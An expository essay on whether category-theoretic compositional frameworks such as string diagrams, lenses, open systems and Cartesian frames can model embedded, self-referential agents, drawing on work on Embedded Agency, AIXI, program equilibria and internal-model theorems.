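# Whether compositional frameworks can represent embedded and self-referential agents

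## What an embedded agent is, and what a compositional framework is

An embedded agent is part of the world it models and is made of the same stuff as its environment. A person is an embedded agent, and so is a program that can inspect the computer it runs on. Other parts of the world can read, copy or alter such an agent, and a complete model of its world would have to include the agent itself. A compositional framework is a theory for computing the behaviour of a whole from the behaviour of its parts and how they connect. Most such frameworks for agents come from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes and mappings combine. They represent an agent as a part with an interface, which is connected to an environment by wires. The interface consists of the typed inputs and outputs through which the agent and the rest of the world can affect each other.

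The two ideas fit together awkwardly because a compositional framework builds a system by wiring together parts that are already separate, while an embedded agent is a part of the world with no boundary given in advance. Existing theorems only partly answer whether such a framework can still represent an embedded agent.

### Agents outside and inside their world

The usual starting point is *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. It contrasts two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. For him the game is a function from button presses to pixels, and he plays well by choosing the presses that give the best result. He can hold in his head every game he might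 be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game.

Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, and she is not given a function from actions to outcomes. Her choice of action is itself a fact about the environment, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others. She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store an exact model of it, let alone a model of every way it might be.

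Alexei has a precise counterpart in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could be generating what it has seen, gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler worlds count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in all computable environments. But AIXI is not computable, so none of the worlds it considers can contain a working copy of it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this kind dualistic, because the agent and its environment are made of different stuff and interact only through fixed channels. An embedded agent differs in four ways. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about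 itself and improve itself, and its parts resemble the parts of its environment. These traits are related. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain other copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's outputs are.

The survey sorts the open problems into four groups. *Decision theory* concerns what it means for such an agent to choose. The standard method is to choose the action *a* that maximizes *f*(*a*), but Emmy has no *f*. If an exact copy of her faces the same choice, she cannot even be sure whether her decision determines one action or two. *Embedded world-models* are models small enough to fit inside the agent. Bayesian reasoning starts with a set of complete hypotheses and eliminates those that the evidence contradicts, which gives little guidance to an agent too small to hold even one correct hypothesis.

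*Robust delegation* concerns an agent that builds a more capable successor, or grows into one, and wants its goals to be preserved. It has to trust reasoning that it cannot predict step by step, as a driver does when planning a route through a strange city and leaving the details for later. *Subsystem alignment* concerns whether an agent's parts work toward its goals. An agent that wants to save the world may set up a process whose only aim is to make money, and that process may end up working against the agent's goal. Demski and Garrabrant treat all four groups as aspects of one problem, and their survey is more valuable for stating that problem than for any solution it offers.

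One of their remarks is directly relevant to category theory. To test agents on a decision problem, a theorist writes the problem down and plugs in each agent in turn. A theorist who can do this has already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole, and that, they write, "is most of the work". Category theory has a well-developed account of parts, holes and ways of plugging parts into holes.

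### Boxes, wires and functors

Take a factory line with two machines. A press turns a steel sheet into a panel, and a paint booth turns a panel into a painted panel:

press: sheet → panel

paint: panel → painted panel

Sheets, panels and painted panels are the *objects* of a category, and the processes that turn one into another are its *arrows*. A category is a collection of objects and arrows with a rule for composition. If *f* goes from A to B and *g* goes from B to C, there is an arrow *f* · *g* from A to C, read as "*f*, then *g*". Composition follows two laws. Grouping does not matter, so (*f* · *g*) · *h* = *f* · (*g* · *h*), and every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. The objects act as types that determine which arrows can be composed. A sheet can be pressed and then painted, but painting cannot be followed by pressing, because pressing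 requires a sheet and painting produces a painted panel.

A second line can run beside the first, where a lathe turns a rod into a bolt and a bath coats the bolt. Parallel composition, written ⊗, puts two processes side by side, so press ⊗ lathe takes a sheet and a rod and returns a panel and a bolt. A category with this second kind of composition, in which objects can also swap places, is a *symmetric monoidal category*. Its arrows can be drawn as *string diagrams*, in which boxes stand for arrows and wires for objects. In *String Diagrams for Assembly Planning*, Master, Patterson and colleagues (2019) used these diagrams to plan how to build LEGO models, with sub-assemblies as wires and joining steps as boxes, and then ran the plans in a Minecraft simulation.

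The drawing absorbs some of the algebra. Both of these formulas describe the two factory lines:

(press · paint) ⊗ (lathe · coat)

(press ⊗ lathe) · (paint ⊗ coat)

The first runs along each line and then sets the lines side by side, while the second goes stage by stage. Both give the same diagram, and the laws of a symmetric monoidal category make them equal. *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026) restates the general theorem that two arrows are provably equal from those laws exactly when the same diagram can express both, so a calculation with diagrams is a proof.

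A diagram so far is only syntax. It gets its meaning from a *functor*, a map from one category to another that sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows and preserves identities and composition, so that F(*f* · *g*) = F(*f*) · F(*g*). *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (Piedeleu and Zanasi, 2023) describes meaning this way, as a functor out of the category of diagrams. In practice, calling this "compositional" means that the meaning of the whole diagram depends only on the meanings of the pieces and how they fit together.

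In the factory, energy use meets this demand, because the total is the sum of what each machine uses, whether the machines stand in sequence or side by side. Running time fails it under the obvious rule, which adds times in sequence and takes the longer time in parallel. Suppose the press takes one minute, painting five, the lathe five and coating one. The first formula gives six minutes, since each line takes six. The second gives ten, because it counts the slower machine's five minutes at each of the two stages. The same diagram gets two durations, so total duration under this rule is not a compositional meaning. Recording the delay from each input to each output separately fixes the problem, since both formulas then give six minutes for the painted panel and six for the coated bolt.

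The same issue arises whenever theorists *black-box* a part, keeping only its behaviour at the interface and ignoring how it works inside. They must keep enough to determine the behaviour of the whole. A table of delays may be enough for a paint booth, but it is much less obvious what would be enough for an agent whose neighbours can read its source code.

In a plain symmetric monoidal category, wires may cross, but they may not fork or loop back. Piedeleu and Zanasi catalogue variants that add such abilities. *Traced* categories have feedback, which any account of an agent and its environment needs, since actions go out and observations come back. *Copy-delete* categories let a wire split or end. *Closed* categories have, for any objects A and B, an object that represents the processes from A to B, so a process can itself travel along a wire as data. Closed categories matter for embedded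 agents because an agent in a string diagram is a box, and a box can read or copy only what arrives on its wires. For an agent to read another agent, or itself, some description of a box has to travel on a wire.

### What composition promises for agents

Compositional frameworks are attractive partly because they help with proofs. Piedeleu and Zanasi point out that scientists often treat network diagrams as indivisible wholes, with no formal account of how to decompose them, and so cannot reason about them piece by piece. String diagrams make this possible. If a property holds for every elementary box, and both kinds of composition preserve it, then it holds for every system built from those boxes. Engineers can also replace a part with another that behaves the same way without redoing the rest of the analysis. But composition does not always preserve useful properties such as safety, so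 someone has to prove that it does each time.

Agents seem well suited to this treatment. Reinforcement learning, active inference and AIXI-style agents use very different mathematics, but *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for AGI* (2026) finds in all of them the structural intuition that an agent is a compositional system that turns perceptions into actions while updating an internal state. Category theorists already had tools with roughly this structure, including lenses, which describe parts that send out a signal and receive a response, and open systems, which have ports that can connect to an environment.

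*The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes a programming language in which agents built on large language models are typed boxes. These models have limited memory for conversation, and when it fills up, an outside process has to shorten it. Waites built this process as a second box. It tracks how much text has accumulated and, past a threshold, pauses the agent, fetches its memory, has another model summarise it, writes the summary back and resumes the agent. Waites wants such schemes to be modular and type-checked so that researchers can swap and compare them. The compiler turns an eight-line protocol into the complex wiring that carries it out.

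He then set the threshold to zero, so that a single message triggered a compression, and asked the agent whether it had been through one. It said no. It could describe the summary in its memory, but explained it as a briefing from the start of the conversation. Once Waites supplied a count of past compressions along with the messages, the agent answered correctly. This is anecdotal evidence from one conversation with one model, but the diagram shows why the agent failed. The designer could see both boxes, but no wire carried information about the second one to the agent. So a system can be fully compositional even if its parts have no representation of the composition.

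The research communities behind the two ideas met in May 2021, at a six-session online summit between researchers from MIRI and the Topos Institute, a centre for category theory in Berkeley. Garrabrant organised it with David Spivak and Andrew Critch. Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* describes a "hammer and nail situation" in which category theorists had tools for building abstractions and many people in AI safety felt they lacked good ones. Hirsh, in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, thought the summit brought the two sides together well but noted a "conversational gap", in which safety researchers posed problems and category theorists questioned the terms. He suggested a second summit to test the abstractions on real problems. The institutions then moved apart. In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would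 leave to work independently, because the institute's senior figures doubted that such research would succeed in time. Several of the category theorists joined a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The mathematician John Baez, in *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), lists a project there by David Jaz Myers, Sophie Libkind and Spivak, who all spoke at the summit. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* shows that by May 2026 the programme had narrowed to a mathematical toolkit for verifying software and its use in cybersecurity. The two fields still share some ideas. In a forum thread of March 2026, Moby-Dick's *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, Baez wrote that most people who combine category theory with AI safety work on the ARIA programme, and Jonty Male replied that research on the foundations of agency was using more and more of the same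 tools.

### Four tests

Hirsh saw in the category theorists' objections a method like the one mathematicians used to escape Russell's paradox. The paradox arose because naive set theory assumed that any description defines a set, so mathematicians dropped that assumption and stated which constructions produce sets. "Agent" and "control" may need similar treatment. At the summit, someone answered a remark about controlling AI by asking whether a thermostat controls a room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. That is a fair question, but it helps only if some structure then replaces the dropped assumption.

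Several assumptions are at stake for embedded agents, and a framework may do without one while it relies on another, so it is better to ask four questions than one. For each question, the framework has to define the notion in its own terms, not just label a box with it, and come with either a construction or a proof that no construction exists.

1. Can the line between agent and environment be derived or changed, not only assumed? In a string diagram somebody draws the box first. A framework passes if it can start from a world with no agent marked in it and work out where the boundaries could lie, or if it lets a boundary move while the system runs, as when an agent acquires a new sensor or divides in two.

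2. Can a model of the world sit inside the world it models? Size is one obstacle, since an exact model of everything would include an exact model of the agent, and the agent would have to fit inside its own head. Self-reference is another, and more memory does not remove it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a map of a road still under construction, where the builders will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong. No accurate map of that road exists. A good theory would say which models that include themselves are possible and which are not.

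3. Can an agent reason soundly about its own reasoning and its own make-up? Reasoning is sound if it never leads from truths to a falsehood. An agent that considers rewriting itself needs some ground for trusting the result, and it is natural to look for that ground in the reliability of its own proofs. Mathematical logic sets strict limits on this. The question about make-up is more modest: whether the agent can represent the parts it consists of and the way they connect, as Waites's agent could not until he told it.

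4. Can it evaluate choices that its own algorithm rules out? A deterministic agent with a given input returns one action, and that it does so is a mathematical fact. To ask what would follow from another action is to entertain a *logical counterfactual*, the supposition that a computation returns a value other than the one it in fact returns. Agents need such suppositions to compare their options, and in the five-and-ten problem, a choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, an agent that handles them badly can take the five. For someone looking at the diagram from outside there is no difficulty: one removes the agent's box, puts in a box that acts differently and recomputes the whole. The agent has to make the comparison from inside, while it is the box.

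## The fixed interface and the argument that it leaves embedded agents out

To work out what happens when an agent and its environment run together, a modeller has to define what is inside each box of the string diagram and how connecting the boxes affects them. The main argument against using the standard definitions for embedded agents starts from the definitions themselves.

### Open systems and lenses

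An *open system* has internal states and an interface. The simplest kind is the Moore machine, which *Structured Active Inference (Extended Abstract)* (2024) defines as a set of states S with two functions:

readout *r*: S → O

update *u*: S × I → S

The interface is the pair (O, I), where O is the set of possible outputs and I is the set of possible inputs. At each step, the machine produces the output for its current state, receives an input and moves to the state that the update function gives. For example, a thermostat with the states "on" and "off" outputs heat or no heat and receives a temperature as input. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025) extends this model to systems that change continuously according to differential equations.

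A *lens* converts one interface into another. A lens from (O, I) to (P, J) consists of a forward map *f*: O → P, which turns old outputs into new ones, and a backward map *g*: O × J → I, which computes the old input from the old output and the new input. For example, a lens could convert Fahrenheit input readings for a thermostat that works in Celsius. The adapted machine has the readout *f*(*r*(*s*)) and the update *u*(*s*, *g*(*r*(*s*), *j*)), where *s* is the state and *j* the new input. Its set of states stays the same, as *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021) points out.

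To join an agent to an environment, take two machines such that the outputs of each are the inputs of the other. Let the agent have states X and the environment states Y. Side by side they form one machine with states X × Y. The lens that connects them has a forward map that discards both outputs, so nothing leaves the pair, and a backward map that swaps them, so the agent's output becomes the environment's input and the environment's output becomes the agent's. The result is

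(*x*, *y*) ↦ (*u*_agent(*x*, *r*_env(*y*)), *u*_env(*y*, *r*_agent(*x*)))

This is a *closed system*, a set of states with a function from that set to itself. It has no inputs or outputs left.

The agent and environment boxes are the same kind of thing. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit for a more general setting. It defines an interface as a pair of finite sets, one of actions and one of observations. An agent is a rule that turns any history ending in an observation into probabilities for the next action. An environment is a rule that turns any history ending in an action into probabilities for the next observation. Swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

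Black-boxing a machine here means keeping only its behaviour, which is the function from input sequences to output sequences when the machine starts in a given state. Suppose one agent stores its last input and shows it, while another stores the opposite of its last input and shows the opposite of what it stores. Their insides differ but their behaviour is the same, so swapping one for the other doesn't change how the environment runs.

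### A world of two bits

Let the agent be a single bit *a* and the environment a single bit *e*. Each shows its value to the other. At every step the agent copies the environment, and the environment becomes 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they agree, an operation called XOR:

*a*′ = *e*

*e*′ = *a* XOR *e*

This world has four states, written as pairs *ae*. State 00 maps to itself, and the other three form the loop 01 → 11 → 10 → 01.

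Now define a new bit *b* = *a* XOR *e*. Anyone who knows *b* and *e* can recover *a*, so these two bits describe the world just as completely. Since *b*′ = *a*′ XOR *e*′ = *e* XOR (*a* XOR *e*) = *a*, and *a* is the same as *b* XOR *e*, the rules become

*b*′ = *b* XOR *e*

*e*′ = *b*

This description is again a pair of one-bit machines wired together, but *a* is no longer one of them. The original agent was distinguished only by copying its partner, and here the bit that does so is *e*, which used to be the environment. In a third description, which uses *a* and *b*, *b* does the copying. Apart from exchanging 0s and 1s, these are the only ways to split the four states into two bits, and the rules have the same form in each. The closed system consists only of a fixed state and a loop of three states, which doesn't determine where the agent ends.

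The example is easy partly because each bit exposes its whole state. If parts can do that, any way of writing a closed system's states as pairs splits the system into two correctly wired machines. A boundary is informative about the system only when the interface is narrow, so that each part is unaffected by most of what happens in the other.

### The argument

The case against the standard model has three premises.

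1. The modeller fixes every interface before the dynamics run.
2. What the rest of the system does depends on a part only through that part's behaviour at its interface.
3. Other things can read, copy, predict and damage an embedded agent through facts about its insides.

If all three hold, the standard model omits what matters most about embedded agents.

The premise that interfaces are fixed is accurate for this formalism. In *Dynamical Systems and Sheaves* (2016), the shape of a box determines its input and output ports, and a system that "inhabits" the box cannot add a port. *Polynomial Functors* (2023) allows more flexible interfaces, where the inputs a machine can receive may depend on its current output, but the modeler still specifies the full range of possibilities in advance.

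The premise about behaviour needs qualifying, because the model of the whole system does contain the agent's internal workings. *Categorical Semantics of Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2020) builds the composite of several machines from their states, functions and wiring, and the composite's state records the state of every component. But in the formula for the closed system, the agent's state *x* enters the environment's update only as *r*_agent(*x*). The modeller can inspect whatever the readout leaves out, but no other part of the system can respond to it.

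The remaining claim is about the world, and it is hard to deny for anything physical. Demski and Garrabrant note that Emmy, unlike Alexei, cannot treat herself as an indivisible atom. If a rock crushes a robot's processor, the damage does not come through the robot's camera. Someone with a copy of the robot's memory can predict its next move without observing its behavior.

### Two programs that read each other

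The open-source prisoner's dilemma is a clear test because it defines precisely what it means to read an agent's insides. In the ordinary game, two players each cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns one unit more whatever the other player does, so players who choose separately end up with 1 each. In the open-source version, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before it moves.

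*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses run(π‖π′) for the move that program π makes after reading π′. When π₁ plays against π₂, their moves are run(π₁‖π₂) and run(π₂‖π₁). A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of CliqueBot form a program equilibrium because they earn 2 each, while a player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable here, which it never is in the ordinary one-shot game.

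It is also fragile, because if one player adds a harmless comment to the copy, the other program defects. This is a problem for the premise about behaviour, as a simpler case shows. Two programs that cooperate with everyone, and differ only in that one contains a comment, are the same function from opponents to moves, so black-boxing makes them the same part. But a program that cooperates only with the exact text of one of them will treat them differently, so no diagram whose wires carry only moves can represent that program.

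The difficulty also arises for programs that do not compare texts. DupocBot searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Duclaux and colleagues describe it as robust to superficial differences in code, and two copies of it do cooperate when the length limit is large enough. But two programs can behave identically while one is so convoluted that any proof that it will cooperate exceeds the limit, so DupocBot also responds to more than its opponent's behaviour.

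### Putting the insides on a wire

A defender of the standard model can answer that the wires should carry code as well as moves. Each box would first output its source text, then take in the other's text, and then output a move. The lens that joins the boxes would swap the texts, making the open-source game an ordinary composite of two open systems. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) treats a program this way, as a function from the opponent's program to a move or a random choice of moves. In its account, a program needs no special wire to access its own text, because programmers can write it as a quine, which reproduces its own source code.

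This answer works, but it has two drawbacks. First, black-boxing stops being useful. If two boxes count as equivalent only when their texts match, an engineer can never replace a part with a differently written one that does the same job. Second, nothing in the wiring ensures that the text on the wire is the text of the program in the box, so a box could send out CliqueBot's code and then defect. Duclaux and colleagues rule this out by definition, since π stands for both the program that runs and the program that the opponent reads. No such stipulation is needed when someone opens up a physical agent and examines its mechanism.

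The interface can also carry part of the code. Duclaux and colleagues introduce a *transparency map*, which takes the opponent's actual program and returns a probability distribution over programs. The player's program receives this distribution as its belief about the opponent. If the map puts all the probability on the true program, the result is the open-source game. If it returns the same distribution for every opponent, the program gets no information about the one it faces, and the result is the ordinary dilemma. The map might also reveal only that the opponent belongs to the same family of models. In their experiments, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged under replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more become more common. Two modellers who disagree about what the interface carries can therefore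 predict different behaviour from the same programs.

Damage can be modelled in the same way. The modeller adds an input such as "lose the left arm", and the update function sends the agent to a state with one arm. This works for every kind of damage the modeller lists. But physical accidents can alter any component, so a complete list would let the environment overwrite the agent's entire state, and a complete reading channel would expose that state to everyone. At that limit, any division of the world's states gives a valid pair of boxes, as it did in the two-bit world, so drawing the boxes conveys no information. A fixed interface can therefore accommodate each way of reaching inside an agent, but with each addition it loses some of what made interfaces attractive.

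*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) starts without a box. It defines a class of environments whose dynamics can simulate any algorithm and confine any finite computation to a bounded portion of the state. An embedded agent is an automaton that the environment simulates on such a portion. Because the agent is part of the world's state, the world's rule can damage it directly, without a special channel. The modeller still has to specify which portion is the agent.

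### The interface as a modelling choice

A second defence is that fixed interfaces do no harm, because a modeller fixes one only for the length of an analysis and can pick another for the next. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that whether a system counts as an agent at all depends on a chosen frame of reference. On this view, the two-bit world has several good descriptions, and the question of which bit is really the agent has no answer.

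That seems right about the two bits, but in other cases the choice of boundary matters. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* cites a result by Jiang (2019) that the optimal policy of a reinforcement learning agent can change with its boundary. Suppose two robots with the same code and the same past experiences play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. If we draw the boundary around one robot and hold the other's move fixed, defecting earns it one unit more. If we draw the boundary around both, they earn 2 each by cooperating and 1 each by defecting, so cooperating is better. An outside modeller can compare the two analyses, but Emmy, faced with an exact copy of herself, has to decide where her boundary lies before she can decide what to do, and she cannot leave that choice to an observer.

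Engineers sometimes choose the interface. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that consist of a language model, which predicts text, and a separately engineered runtime, which builds the prompts, stores memories, runs tools and enforces permissions. The two communicate only through a narrow protocol of text and function calls, which makes it easy for developers to log what the model does, sandbox it and limit its access to tools. But the model can take account of a permission or a stored memory only if the runtime writes it into the protocol, much as Waites's agent could report its compressions only once he had supplied the count. Superficial changes to the format can also alter the model's behaviour even when the task stays the same. The paper treats the split as a design decision with two main alternatives: services that leave control with people, and integrated agents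 that learn more of the control themselves and are harder to audit. This split between model and runtime is inside the agent, and is separate from the boundary between the whole agent and the world.

### AIXI as part of what it predicts

Interfaces also shape what an agent believes. Researchers usually assume that the most direct way of embedding AIXI, Hutter's dualistic agent, fails. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove this in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

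Write *a*₁, *a*₂, … for the agent's actions and *e*₁, *e*₂, … for its percepts, each of which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI's beliefs are a weighted mixture of possible environments ν:

ξ^AI(*e*₁…*e*ₜ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₜ) = Σ *w*_ν ν(*e*₁…*e*ₜ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₜ)

The double bar means that the actions are given, so the environments assign probabilities only to percepts. *Joint AIXI* instead treats the record *a*₁*e*₁*a*₂*e*₂… as one sequence that a single process produced. Its beliefs are a universal mixture ξ_U over such sequences, which covers every distribution that a computer can approximate from below. It predicts percepts using the mixture's conditional probabilities, which define an environment ξ^U, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under ξ^U. Hypotheses that predicted the agent's latest action gain weight, so joint AIXI treats its own choices as evidence about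 the world.

Wyeth and Hutter test this on a trivial environment in which each percept repeats the action. If the agent outputs 1 it gets reward 1, and if it outputs 0 it gets reward 0. They prove that there is an infinite sequence of actions for which

ξ^U(*a*₁…*a*ₜ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₜ) → 0 as *t* → ∞

Joint AIXI assigns the true record of percepts a probability that shrinks to zero, even though the pattern is simple. AIXI's own mixture includes the copying environment with a fixed positive weight, so the probability it assigns to the true record never falls below that weight. Therefore, no constant *c* > 0 makes ξ^U at least *c* times ξ^AI on every history. The usual learning guarantees rely on inequalities of this kind. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that the inequality also fails in the other direction.

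The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because joint AIXI may never produce the harmful sequence of actions. That sequence is uncomputable, and the proof treats it as the work of an adversary because joint AIXI is itself harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, which makes it difficult to guarantee anything about its actions from within. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments. The failure also depends on the fact that ξ_U's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Once they rescale these to add up to 1, the probability of the correct next percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment that their framework covers, whatever the actions, provided the percepts never stop. They doubt that this result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

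Their paper also defines dualism in terms of probability. Suppose the prior treats policy and environment as independent, so that the weight of a pair is the weight of the policy times the weight of the environment. Then the joint mixture factors, and its predictions about percepts match AIXI's up to a constant factor. So an agent can include its actions in its model of the world and still reason like a dualist, if it assumes that facts about itself are no evidence about everything else.

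*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its agents have beliefs about "universes", each of which describes the agent and its environment together, and the prior favours universes with short descriptions. A universe that contains two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the prior leads each agent to expect that others like it will act as it does. Such an agent can cooperate with its twin in the prisoner's dilemma. The paper proves that these agents approach a form of equilibrium if the true universe is among their hypotheses. It meets this condition with reflective oracles, which earlier variants of AIXI also used. The agents predict their own actions, but they still have separate streams of actions and percepts. In the most radical proposal that Wyeth and Hutter mention, by Orseau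 and Ring, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that this proposal assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

### When a state counts as a model

Control theorists study the relation between a system and its surroundings by starting with a controller that works and asking what its success implies about its internal structure. According to the *internal model principle*, a controller that reliably counteracts disturbances must, under certain assumptions, contain a model of what causes them. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate the principle with ideas from categorical systems theory.

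Their set-up has an environment that runs by itself, a plant that the environment disturbs, and a controller that reads the plant and acts on it. For systems without inputs, M is a model of X if there is a map μ from the states of X onto the states of M such that updating a state *x* of X and then applying μ gives the same result as applying μ and then updating. M is then a coarser version of X, and their states still correspond under μ after each update.

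Baltieri and colleagues assume that the full system eventually reaches the target states and remains there, and that from then on the controller's next state no longer depends on the plant. An example is a street lamp near the equator, where day and night each last about twelve hours, with a timer that uses a light sensor until it is in step with the sky and then simply switches every twelve hours. Baltieri and colleagues prove that a controller meeting these assumptions is a model of the entire settled system, which includes the environment, the plant and *the controller itself*. They describe this as embedding in Demski and Garrabrant's sense. To show that the controller models the environment alone, as in the classical principle, they must also assume that each settled state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the full system, an assumption they find hard to motivate.

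The Bayesian reading uses the map μ in reverse, assigning to each controller state the set of all full-system states that μ sends there. An observer can treat that set as the controller's belief. When the timer is in its "on" state, the belief is that it is night, the lamp is lit and the timer is on. Baltieri and colleagues prove that these beliefs change over time as Bayesian filtering requires. Filtering means tracking a changing hidden state from observations, and their version uses sets of possibilities without numerical probabilities. The filtering is very limited, because observations never change the beliefs and the beliefs for different controller states never overlap.

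So a part's state can be a model of a whole that includes the part. Size is not an obstacle because the model leaves so much out. But the map in the theorem discards everything except the controller's state, so the resulting belief includes which state the controller is in but nothing about how it works or where its boundary lies. The map is also part of the analyst's description, and the controller has no mechanism that computes it. Many good controllers also violate the assumption that they can stop reading the plant. For example, a controller that has to keep a noisy system within a margin of error must keep reacting to it.

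A follow-up by Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drops that assumption. An observer picks a set of good joint states of the agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if this set contains a non-empty subset R that the dynamics never leave. The observer then interprets the agent in state *x* as believing that the environment is in one of the states *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in R. Virgo and colleagues prove that the dynamics never leave R exactly when these beliefs update consistently with the agent's actions and sensor readings. Every good regulator therefore has a model of its environment, even when it is regulating its own internal state. The model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, and attributing one to it is of little use.

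The two-bit world shows how much depends on the observer. If every state except 00 is good, the loop of three states never leaves the good set, so it can serve as R. With *a* as the agent, *a* = 0 counts as certainty that *e* is 1, and *a* = 1 counts as having no idea what *e* is. The observer could instead draw the boundary so that *e* is the agent and *b* the environment. The state 00 is the same in both descriptions, so the good set is unchanged, but *e* = 0 now counts as certainty that *b* is 1. Virgo and colleagues accept that the observer decides where to draw the boundary, but they suggest removing the observer by studying every possible division of a system into agent and environment at once. They expect category theory to be well suited to this task. Cartesian frames, which use an older construction called a Chu space, are one way to attempt it.

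## Cartesian frames: deriving the line between agent and environment

Anyone drawing a string diagram must first decide what the agent is. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) instead starts with a set of possible worlds that contains no agent, and treats every division into agent and environment as a *frame* that a theorist applies to those worlds. The same worlds can have many frames, and most of the theory is about how these frames relate to each other.

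### Worlds as entries in a matrix

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A *Cartesian frame* over W consists of a set A of ways the agent can be, a set E of ways the environment can be, and a function

· : A × E → W

The function gives the world *a* · *e* that results when the agent is *a* and the environment is *e*. If the sets are finite, the frame is a matrix with a row for each *a*, a column for each *e*, and worlds as entries. Decision theorists routinely use tables like this, and *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents the idea to philosophers as a generalised decision matrix. Mathematicians already called this object a *Chu space*, but Garrabrant renamed it because he reads it as a theory of agency.

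The definition has no inputs, outputs or time steps. A world can be an entire history, and a row can be an entire policy. Garrabrant hopes to recover inputs, outputs and time steps from the pattern of entries. He compares this to working out the order of moves in a game from only a table of strategies and outcomes, and to Judea Pearl's methods for inferring a causal diagram from a joint probability distribution.

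### Control and observation

In his main example the environment is rain or sun, and the agent carries an umbrella or doesn't:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | *ur* | *us* |
| no umbrella | *nr* | *ns* |

A property of worlds is a subset S of W. The agent can *ensure* S if some row lies entirely inside S, and can *prevent* S if some row lies entirely outside it. It *controls* S if it can do both. This agent controls exactly two properties: carrying an umbrella {*ur*, *us*} and not carrying one {*nr*, *ns*}. Controllable properties take the place of outputs. They include whatever follows from the agent's immediate movements, so a theorist doesn't have to decide whether a speaker's output is the motion of the mouth or the words.

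An agent can *observe* S if it can make its behavior depend on whether S holds. Formally, for any two rows *a*₀ and *a*₁, there must be a row *a* that agrees with *a*₀ in every column where *a*'s entry is in S and with *a*₁ in every other column. In the two-by-two frame, the agent cannot observe rain because the policy "umbrella if it rains, otherwise none" would be the row *ur*, *ns*, which is not in the matrix.

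Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a set of slides, then lets the agent know the weather before it chooses. The matrix gains two rows:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | *ur* | *us* |
| no umbrella | *nr* | *ns* |
| umbrella only if rain | *ur* | *ns* |
| umbrella only if sun | *nr* | *us* |

The agent now observes rain, without any added sensor or wire, because its options are closed under "if it rains do this, otherwise do that". It also controls two further properties, that its umbrella matches the weather and that it doesn't. With only one of the new rows, it would still not observe rain, because the definition requires every such combination. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who summarised the theory for his *Alignment Newsletter*, notes that this criterion is black-or-white. Ordinary perception is less strict, since an agent may be able to act on what it sees in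 some ways but not in others.

Garrabrant proves that if there is at least one environment, no property is both controllable and observable. Suppose the agent can observe S, and some column *e* contains both a world outside S, reached by *a*₀, and a world inside S, reached by *a*₁. The agent must then have a row that copies *a*₀ if S holds and *a*₁ if it doesn't. If this row's entry in column *e* is in S, it equals *a*₀ · *e*, which is not in S. If the entry is outside S, it equals *a*₁ · *e*, which is in S. Both cases are impossible, so every column must lie wholly inside or wholly outside S. But if S were also controllable, one row would lie wholly inside S and another wholly outside it, so every column would contain both kinds of world. Shah likens the impossible policy to the sentence "this sentence is false".

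The converse fails, as the two-by-two frame shows: its rain column is pure, and still the agent cannot observe rain.

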